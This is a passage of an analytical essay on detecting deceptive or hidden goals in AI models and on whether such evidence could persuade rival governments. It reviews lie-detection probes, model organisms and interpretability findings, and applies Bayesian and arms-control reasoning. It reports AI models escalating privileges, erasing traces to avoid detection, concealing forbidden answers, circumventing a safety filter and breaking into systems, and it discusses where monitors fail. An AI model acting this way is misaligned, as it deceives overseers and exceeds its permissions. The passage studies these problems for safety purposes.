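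The organisms wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They tried four lie detectors and scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had scored 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but it scored 0.52 on the organisms. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the conversations.

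Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detection methods cannot support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". They distinguish this from the more modest hope that a lie detector could give auditors a useful clue alongside other evidence. Shulman's argument depends on something close to the stronger standard, because governments are unlikely to reorganise their AI programmes on weaker evidence.

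Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven organisms from the same project and an eighth of their own. Their probe had to distinguish false denials of a goal the model had from true denials of a goal it didn't have. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about the user's gender. The probes had learned from the 163,016 transcripts, a larger and more varied training set than the earlier study used. The results call for some caution because the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor could confirm from the written reasoning, which may have left out harder cases.

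The researchers also tested a method that ignores the internals. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how much probability it gave to each reply. This *self-report* had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The models did not confess, but the probability they gave to confessing was about as informative as the probe. Detecting a model's hidden goal may therefore not always require access to its internals. Self-report might fail on a model that had learned to conceal its goal more thoroughly. The internals would then matter more, but this experiment can't show whether the probe would still work.

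Auditors can also search for a goal without knowing in advance what it is, as an inspector would have to. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This suggests that access to the weights helps, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the contest doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a later study in which tools for examining internals did not improve an automated auditor's performance.

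### What developers find in their own models

AI companies have begun using these methods on their newest models before release. In February 2026, Anthropic tried several of them as practical tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, described findings from using the methods on a larger scale.

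A probe tests for one property that researchers chose beforehand. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many *features*, only some of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature mainly by reading the text that activates it most. The company also trained a version of the model to describe activations in ordinary language. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can include made-up details, and gives more weight to concepts that come up repeatedly.

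Two episodes from early versions of Mythos Preview come closest to what Shulman had in mind. In one, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In a comment, the model wrote that the self-erasure was to keep later file comparisons clean. As it ran the clean-up commands, a feature for strategic manipulation was active, and the description in ordinary language was "cleanup to avoid detection".

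In the other episode, the model had instructions not to look at database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. None of the worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so it probably saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active after the answer appeared. The search would have looked the same to an outside observer whether it was accidental or deliberate, but the model's internals can help distinguish the two.

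Both episodes involved deception in progress, but neither revealed a goal beyond finishing the task. The model had also exposed its deception in writing, calling its first scheme "sneaky" and saying that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final version.

Other cases were harder to interpret. In one, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model left a gap and a note telling the user to add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but the plain-language descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model knew it was getting around a check but didn't think this was wrong. In another session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe code was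 active. When researchers amplified that feature, the model often refused to continue, so the feature could act as a warning to the model as much as a motive. In either case, an inspector who reported a hostile plan because these features were active would have gone beyond the evidence.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In conversations designed to test its behaviour, the internals showed some such awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of those the model didn't mention it. In real coding sessions inside the company, the figure was about 0.3% (seven of roughly 2,700 turns). Suppressing this awareness in an earlier version made the model somewhat more willing to go along with harmful requests, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. This is mildly reassuring, because if the model had been hiding power-seeking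 whenever it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition should have revealed some of it. But the instruments are rough. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the descriptions in ordinary language.

Anthropic has continued to find signs of this kind. Its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 says the model sometimes takes reckless actions to serve a user's goals, and the company reports that the model's internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive.

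### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method relevant to Shulman's claim that a plotting model must represent its plot. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t would change the activations in the final layer, at that position and every later one. They average this effect over positions and over 1,000 varied texts:

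J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ gives its typical effect on the final layer. The researchers then use the model's own method for converting its final layer into a score for each word in its vocabulary, and read off the highest-scoring words. Averaging over many texts removes effects peculiar to one context and leaves the model's general disposition to mention a concept.

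In tests of alignment, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens when nothing similar appeared in the model's output. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared when the model seemed to recognise a test, and removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had been concealing. The researchers also examined two models trained to be misaligned. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that pandered to the biases of its grading system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These results are evidence about the models' standing goals, or at least their standing tendencies.

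The more interesting result for Shulman is that when the researchers suppress these representations altogether, the model can still speak fluently and understand its input, but it struggles with complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the representations with the thoughts a person can describe and use for deliberate reasoning, as opposed to automatic processing such as staying upright in a chair. If elaborate planning has to pass through concepts that the model could put into words, a plot to seize power is less likely to be hidden in a form nobody can read. However, the lens captures these concepts only approximately. In its basic form it works with single tokens, and many important ideas take several. Researchers who find "secretly" in its output also can't tell from that word alone what the secret is.

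### Plans that wait for an opportunity

All of these instruments have trouble with conditional plans because activations exist only while a model is processing something. A model that would betray its developers if it gained control of a data centre has that disposition in its weights. But while it is correcting somebody's grammar, it may not be computing anything about betrayal, in which case a probe would find no trace of the plan in its activations.

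The nearest thing to a direct test is the eighth organism in *Telling FIBS*, a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to recommend renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only if its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer. It behaved normally with free customers, and it told both groups that it had no hidden goal. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free customers, with a false alarm rate of 2% in both cases.

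An inspector would learn nothing from a probe that flags lies and honest answers equally often. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free customers, and that this persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the model wasn't lying and the probe made no mistake. But an inspector also wants to know what the same weights will do later with a different customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise conclude that probing may not detect any risk if dangerous behaviour comes from a persona that is inactive during the test.

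The probe could barely recognise false denials by the organism that did badly at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 once the researchers included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation. So an inspector might be able to make a plan detectable by showing the model something related to it. This is easier than a behavioural test, which needs an opportunity convincing enough for the model to act on, because the plan only has to become active in the model's internals. But the inspector needs a good guess about what the plan is or what would trigger it.

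If Shulman is right that a waiting model has to keep checking for its chance, developers might also be able to catch it checking by monitoring activations over millions of ordinary conversations. Anthropic already does something similar during training. It flags transcripts in which a worrying feature is unusually active, uses Claude to sort them and discard the uninteresting ones, and has people review the worst. It says it has never used these features as a direct training signal, which is a sensible precaution because training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable. But the model might be waiting for a cue it has never seen, and then it would not need to check for anything in the meantime.

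Earlier research on *sleeper agents* studied models that behave badly only when a particular phrase appears. Simple probes have had some success in detecting them. But these models may have learned a reflex to the phrase rather than be waiting for a chance to misbehave. If so, detecting them would be little evidence that probes could detect a model that weighs up its opportunities.

### Nobody has a confirmed case to test on

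Measuring how often a detector catches deception requires examples correctly labelled as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the necessary examples. The serious danger is *strategic deception*, in which an AI tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Smith et al. found no natural case of this clear enough to serve as a test, so the published error rates come from cases researchers constructed.

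Constructed cases can go wrong in several ways, one of which is that the model may have learned only a habit. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably does not intend to deceive them.

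A model that says something false in a test may also be playing a role. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House who must answer the president's questions about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by writing a scene in which it snapped to attention, with descriptions of its posture. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so a detector that flags acting might miss a real attempt to deceive.

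Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. Its false claim to be Qwen may therefore not have been a lie.

Researchers who train a model organism still have to show that the training produced a belief and not just a habit of saying certain things. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms that others had built and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. They also point out that their own approach is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires finding out what it really believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can uncover. This excludes the models a government should fear most, those whose deception no method could uncover.

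Early versions of Mythos Preview covered their tracks without being asked to, but two episodes are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Anthropic selected them because they looked suspicious. Chinese models provide more examples of untrained deception, because they often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects and no experimenter trained them to do it. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 such questions, and on all but the smallest model their probes separated the most deceptive answers from the most truthful with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is encouraging for detecting lies in models that weren't built for the experiment, but it doesn't help with hidden plans, since a model that repeats the official position is presumably doing what its developers intended. Beijing also might not accept the labels, because they came from an American model, Claude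 Haiku 4.5.

Deception may not even have a single internal signal to detect. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponents can see the pattern and plan around it, but the program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks, because it can find each one through a fresh search for the best move. A model could likewise deceive people whenever that served its purposes without containing any such signal. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly like this, and the Jacobian lens gives some reason to hope that they don't.

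Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does. They think developers will need evidence that a detector works before taking costly steps based on its readings, such as pausing a model's deployment, especially when the model's behaviour gives no other sign of a problem.

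## Would a rival government believe the evidence?

Suppose a good detector at an American laboratory flags an American model as dangerous. Officials in Beijing would see only a report about the model from a rival country, and they would have two reasons to doubt it. Few officials anywhere can judge whether a reading of a model's internals means what the researchers claim, and Washington might gain if China slowed down.

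### Evidence that officials can't check for themselves

The first of these doubts would arise even between allies. Ryan Greenblatt explained why in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025). He calls evidence "legible" if it is clear enough to convince the people who decide what to do.

Greenblatt imagines that developers have trained an extra component to report honestly what a model knows. It reports that an action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People study the action and listen to an explanation, but still can't see how it would do harm. Greenblatt thinks the decision-makers would not take a costly step on this basis, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. He expects the same of a deception probe that fires more often when researchers give a model a fake opportunity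 to escape, which is close to the case Shulman had in mind. He argues that evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many humans can understand if it is to persuade people to take strong action, and that even this may not be enough.

Greenblatt expects evidence from a model's internals to persuade governments least when the model behaves well, which is when they would need it most. If he is right, this is a problem for Shulman's argument.

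Greenblatt accepts that internals could still help in several ways. Reading them could lead researchers to an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible. He warns that the researchers would have to show they hadn't searched too hard, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned. Internals could also help people interpret behaviour they have already seen, as they did when Anthropic's model covered up an answer it had apparently found by accident. He expects such evidence to play only a minor or moderate part in convincing anyone.

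Finally, a reading could trigger a commitment people made beforehand. He imagines a binding contract that would work as a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. This exception may matter most for governments, because they could argue about what a reading means before either knows whose model will fail.

Several readers disputed the argument. One compared probes to EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes act on an EEG when a patient has no outward symptoms, because they have learned which patterns are early signs of illness. If probes had a long record of flagging models that people also caught misbehaving, officials might learn to trust the probe alone. Greenblatt, replying to a similar point, agreed that such a record, which does not yet exist, would help, but thought it might take many cases in models that companies were actually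 using.

Other readers thought the contrast between internals and behaviour was too sharp. They argued that if a probe works well enough, researchers can investigate when it fires and find either behaviour that anyone can understand or a false alarm. One reader doubted that behaviour persuades people either, since Google's Gemini had told a user to kill himself and little seemed to change. Someone else replied that policy staff in Europe still cite the incident. Greenblatt also conceded that he had not spelled out his reasons. His claim is a prediction about how people will react, and he cited Amodei's essay on interpretability, in which Amodei hopes for a smoking gun, as an example of the opposite view.

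Events in 2026 mostly support Greenblatt's view. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, said senior Trump officials had mocked AI safety until Anthropic began briefing on Mythos. They took the subject more seriously once they realised that dangerous capabilities already existed.

Some Chinese commentators have also responded to what AI systems did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zheng Youde wrote in the business newspaper Yicai that such incidents turn loss of control from an abstract worry into something people can observe and test. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, Zheng (郑, 2026) accepted that the break-in had happened, but he treated the chance of a repeat in ordinary use as an open question and denied that a few cases from tests could justify suspending all related research.

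Visible behaviour can also frighten a rival for the wrong reason. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A demonstration of what a model can do gives Beijing reason to fear whoever controls it, but little evidence about whether the model might act against its owners, which is the fear the two governments could share.

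### Who gains if the other side slows down

Chinese officials would judge an American warning in light of American export controls. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

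The suspicion continued after that meeting. Before the 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports this warning in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* and attributes the fear to Washington's habit of citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls. She also cites a July speech in which Xi Jinping said AI must always stay under human control, but opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

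When Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development in September, the state newspaper China Daily called their appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". State newspapers have their own reasons to write this way, but the suspicion has some basis. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* observed that Amodei also supports tighter limits on chip exports to China, to widen America's lead. It noted that safety measures that come with chip restrictions will tend to look like a way to protect an existing advantage. Zheng found it very odd that the companies giving the warnings had kept racing. He didn't think this proved they had invented the danger, but he couldn't rule out that they were using it to strengthen their position.

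An equal pause would not remove this objection. If both countries stop where they are, the leader keeps its lead, so Beijing could see even a sincere offer as a trap. It might also wonder what Washington wants from the talks themselves. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value them partly for insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is a sensible argument to make in Washington but won't reassure Beijing.

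Americans have similar suspicions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community can't believe that China isn't pursuing artificial general intelligence, and wonder whether its focus on practical applications is a "fake out". Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese officials are as uninterested in such systems, or as ignorant of their risks, as they claim. The newspaper adds that Beijing has pleaded that it was behind in past negotiations and won concessions. Americans have also suspected each other. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

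Washington can't take Chinese silence as evidence of safety, either. In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast by the research firm Trivium China, the hosts suggest that Beijing might keep a major AI security incident secret, given how it handled COVID-19.

Distrust seems to be only part of the obstacle. A commentary on the website China-US Focus concludes that it is the main one, since both countries already understand the risks and still weigh every proposal by whether it helps the other side. But Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, points out that Chinese policymakers appear to think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off, and asks why they would agree to slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon. Qi Haotian of Peking University (祁, 2025) argues in *超越二元论* that when governments perceive different levels of risk, they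 become unequally willing to cooperate. Beijing may therefore expect little danger and also distrust an American report of it, with each attitude reinforcing the other.

### How suspicion discounts a report

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest AI systems are dangerous. An American detector catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and Washington reports a positive result.

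If Beijing trusts the report completely, Bayes' rule puts the odds of danger at:

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.05) = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. But suppose Beijing sees an even chance that Washington would have announced a positive result whatever the detector showed. Then it would expect a positive report with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95 if the systems were dangerous, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 if they were safe. The calculation becomes:

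(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.95 / 0.525) ≈ 0.20

This is a probability of 17%, below the 25% at which mutual care became better than racing alone in the earlier payoff example. Washington could assign a probability of 67% and Beijing 17% after the same reading from the same detector.

A better detector would hardly help, as the table shows.

| Chance that the report would be positive regardless | Belief after a report from this detector | Belief after a report from a perfect detector |
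|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 53% |
| 25% | 26% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% | 18% |

Beijing may suspect that Washington's report was predetermined, meaning it would have been positive whatever the detector found. If Beijing puts the chance of that at 50%, perfecting the detector raises its belief in the reported danger by about one percentage point. A second positive report from Washington adds almost nothing, because a government willing to fake the first would also fake the second. Beijing's belief exceeds 25% only if it thinks the chance of a predetermined report is below about 27%.

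The report also makes Washington look less honest. Because Beijing thinks the danger is unlikely, it expects an honest test to come out positive only 13.5% of the time, whereas a predetermined report is always positive. A positive report therefore lowers Beijing's estimate that the report is honest from 50% to 12%. The less likely Beijing thinks the danger is, the more a positive report lowers its trust, even if Beijing is neither paranoid nor acting in bad faith.

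### Making a report harder to fake

A report is more convincing if a government with nothing to report would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose Washington withdraws its most valuable model when it announces the finding, and this persuades Beijing that there is only a 10% chance that the report was predetermined. Beijing's belief then rises to 41%.

The signal is believable only if it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would refuse to make, as in Kydd's model of trust. A mutual freeze proposed by the leader does not meet this condition. A unilateral pause of a few months is more likely to meet it because the leader gives up some of its lead, but that loss is also a reason for Washington not to pause.

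Evidence is also more credible when it comes from someone with less to gain. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems, which it had analysed using GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. A Chinese official has less reason to doubt a report from the victim of an attack than a warning from an American developer that is also asking for export controls.

Even a government that reports its results truthfully can mislead by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose American researchers run 20 independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and announce only the most alarming result. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If Beijing suspects that they did this, a positive report raises its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to only 15%. Greenblatt's warning about searching too hard concerns the same danger.

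The two governments could avoid it by agreeing in advance which tests to run, how many, and what score counts as a positive result. Liu Chong has proposed a common language for risk, which would make such an agreement easier. He runs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. His proposal appeared in the South China Morning Post on 30 September 2026, a few days after Xi and Trump met in Washington. Choi (최) described it for the Korean news agency Newspim in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

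Liu wants the two countries to begin with shared terms for AI risk that governments, companies and researchers can understand. They would decide how much autonomy counts as dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when to slow or stop training because of a growing risk. They would not need to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu thinks the technology is changing too fast for fixed red lines, so he prefers a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. He hopes this minimal framework would survive even if technological competition intensified.

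The proposal can build on existing dialogue and some shared concerns. Since 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI and security, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (肖, 孙, 2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. China's latest AI safety framework also names several risks that worry American researchers, including models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, as The Indian Express reports in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

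Shared terms would make it harder for either government to reinterpret an awkward result afterwards, though they would not guarantee that its reports were true. Both sides could also use them to make the kind of prior commitment that Greenblatt describes. How much the terms helped would depend largely on how precise they were. "Dangerous autonomy" could mean almost anything until someone specifies a test and a score, and a system of continually adjusted responses leaves more room for argument than a fixed threshold. The consultant Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, describes a more modest version for accidents. Each government would first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

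Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about risk, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. The request is reasonable, since outsiders can't verify the risks of models they can't examine. But it comes from an institute linked to a security ministry, so some officials in Washington, too, will suspect a trap.

### Running the test at home

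All of these measures still require Beijing to trust Washington's word. If American researchers publish their method instead, Chinese researchers can run it on Chinese models, choosing the tests and reading the results themselves. A positive result would then raise Beijing's belief from 10% to 67%, as much as a trusted report would.

Replication can also restore some of Washington's credibility. Suppose American and Chinese models share the same faults, so that both are dangerous or neither is. If Beijing receives the suspicious American report and then gets a positive result of its own, its belief in the danger rises to 78%, and its belief that the American report is honest recovers from 12% to 38%. Beijing would still think Washington would probably have announced a positive result whatever it found, but this hardly matters once Beijing has its own evidence.

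The method itself could be rigged. A probe trained by American researchers might respond to some quirk of Chinese models, such as how they answer political questions. Beijing could guard against this by building its own probe from the published recipe, with its own labelled examples, and trying it on models it had deliberately trained to deceive. Like everyone else, it would still lack a confirmed case of deception that arose without such training to test the probe on, but Chinese and American researchers would have the same reasons to solve this scientific problem. China has a growing number of people who could do this work. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

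Publishing exactly how a detector works lets developers train a model to pass it, and publishing research on a model's internals may help people build more capable models. The Center for American Progress nevertheless wants the two countries to share AI research as part of their dialogue. Zheng describes its proposal as covering research on alignment and control whose safety benefits clearly outweigh the risk of spreading capabilities.

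Replication can be even more exact with *open-weight* models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Two teams can run the same test on identical weights and compare results, so a false report about such a model is easy to expose. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and foreigners already test them. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation that found the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with bioweapons. Researchers said in August that its successor, Kimi K3, got around the controls on a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A Chinese laboratory that doubted either result could investigate using the same weights.

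However, while Americans can inspect leading Chinese models, Chinese researchers can't download the weights of Claude or GPT-6. Testing a published model also provides no evidence about a stronger one that its developer has kept private.

If researchers from both countries test an open model together, the result becomes common knowledge between the two governments. A Chinese team that finds dangerous planning in a Chinese model informs only its own government. If Beijing announced the result, Washington would have to ask whether the announcement was a ploy to make America slow down. In a joint test, each team could also choose half of the test cases, so that neither had to trust the other's selection. Li Yan, who heads another institute at CICIR, has suggested that the two countries work together on exercises for extreme AI risks. Li (李), in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, also warns against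 turning safety standards into weapons. Such an exercise would be easier to arrange than a joint test, but it would rehearse a response to danger without producing evidence that the danger exists.

### What a home test leaves open

A test at home might come back negative because the home model is too weak to be dangerous. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, has said that American companies may already sense risks that Chinese developers haven't noticed, and that Chinese companies may have to get closer to the American level to see them. With the same detector as before, a negative result would lower Beijing's estimate for its own model from 10% to about 1%. If officials applied this figure to AI in general, the replication would make them more complacent about the most advanced American models and more certain that the original warning was a trick. Researchers could reduce this risk by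 predicting, before the test, how capable a model must be for the problem to appear.

Replication also shifts part of the trust problem from foreign governments to domestic companies. A Chinese or American developer that wants to release its next model has reason to tell its own government that the test found nothing. According to Concordia, only five of China's ten leading model developers reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. Governments would need to run the tests themselves or send observers, which they have more power to do at home than abroad.

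A government's tests of its own models are much weaker evidence about a rival's. If China found a fault in its models, a similar fault in American ones would be more likely to the extent that the two countries train their models in similar ways. But Beijing would still not know whether American engineers had already fixed it, whether they were secretly training a more dangerous model, or whether Washington intended to stop. Sheehan, quoted in The Korea Times, expects leaders who can't see what the other side is doing on safety to "understandably assume the worst". Beijing could be entirely convinced by its own test and still think that America was racing ahead with a system nobody in China had examined.

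## Can each side check the other's AI without learning its secrets?

Beijing could settle that question only if someone it trusted examined the American system. A probe works on a model's internals, so whoever runs it needs white-box access to the weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal. An inspector who copied them would have the model and need only enough chips to run it, whereas an inspector who memorised a warhead's design would still have to build the warhead. Washington would face the same problem with any model that a Chinese company keeps private.

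### Inspections reveal more than cheating

The conflict is much older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when an agreement to stop would leave both sides better off. They find the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a government can prove it isn't cheating by allowing inspections. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a side was cheating, two governments could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to break it, by adding inspections until neither could gain by cheating.

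In practice, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting government would do better to drop the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can clash. A government gains 40 if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses 60 if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability d. It will comply if

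60d ≥ 40(1 − d), or d ≥ 0.4

The inspecting government values the agreement at 25. But the access it needs to reach d also gives it secrets, which it could exploit for a gain of 100d² by walking out. It will stay if

100d² ≤ 25, or d ≤ 0.5

Inspections that catch between 40% and 50% of cheating satisfy both governments. If the same access reveals twice as much secret information, the upper limit falls to about 35%, which is below the 40% minimum, so no level of inspection satisfies both. The governments could then save the agreement by using a method that reveals less, even if it catches no more cheating.

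Coe and Vaynman's examples include Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. A government whose AI is safe may likewise refuse to let inspectors see it in order to protect its secrets.

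Inspection and secrecy conflict most when the activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, or shares a building with other secrets. The conflict is also worse for a state that hides much of its economy and politics from its own public, which suggests that Beijing would find inspections more threatening than Washington would. Governments can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting only activities that their own spies can monitor. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleship building but not armies or air forces, which they would have needed inspectors to check. Satellites can similarly find many large data centres without inspectors, but they can't show what an AI model is planning.

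### What warhead inspectors worked out

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since they need to know whether an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. One solution is an *information barrier*, a device or procedure that lets an inspector learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. For example, a sealed instrument could measure the radiation from an object, compare it with agreed values, and light a green lamp if they match or a red one if they don't. But the host may fear that the instrument secretly records its measurements, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to show green.

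In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors would send neutrons through the object towards a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host would secretly load each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

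Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. The host loads 700 counts onto the detector behind a dense part of the warhead, where 300 neutrons should get through. It loads 200 onto the detector behind a thinner part, where 800 should get through. With a real warhead, both detectors finish at about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about which part was dense. A fake with a different structure produces uneven totals.

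The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the object and which to use on a warhead already known to be real. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, it has a 50% chance of being caught each round, so it would escape detection through five rounds about 3% of the time.

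Comparing an object with a reference only shows that the two match. This works for warheads because inspectors can obtain a reference they trust, for instance by choosing a warhead at random from missiles on active duty. Nobody has a reference AI model that both governments accept as safe, and two safe models could have completely different weights.

With a zero-knowledge proof, an American company could also, in principle, prove that it had run an agreed probe on a particular model and obtained a low score, without revealing the model's weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the probe, which is a serious obstacle with the largest models. The proof would also show only that the score was low, and whether that means the model is harmless depends on how well the probe works.

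### One inspection from start to finish

If the two governments agreed on a test for dangerous planning, Chinese inspectors who wanted to apply it to an American company's newest model would have to get through five steps.

The company first declares the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the research institute RAND, proposes that companies declare which large computing clusters they own and what they have used them for. The declarations would cover weights, training data and code, but privacy-preserving technology would keep inspectors from reading these directly. The inspectors have to trust that the list is complete, because no test of a declared model can reveal an undeclared one.

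Next, the company commits to the model's weights by giving the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint. It makes the fingerprint with a hash function, a published formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. If the company later presents a different file for testing, the strings won't match. This is probably the most secure step, because the two sides need to trust only the formula, which experts everywhere can examine. But companies update their models often, and even a trivial update changes the whole string, so the governments would have to decide which updates call for a new inspection.

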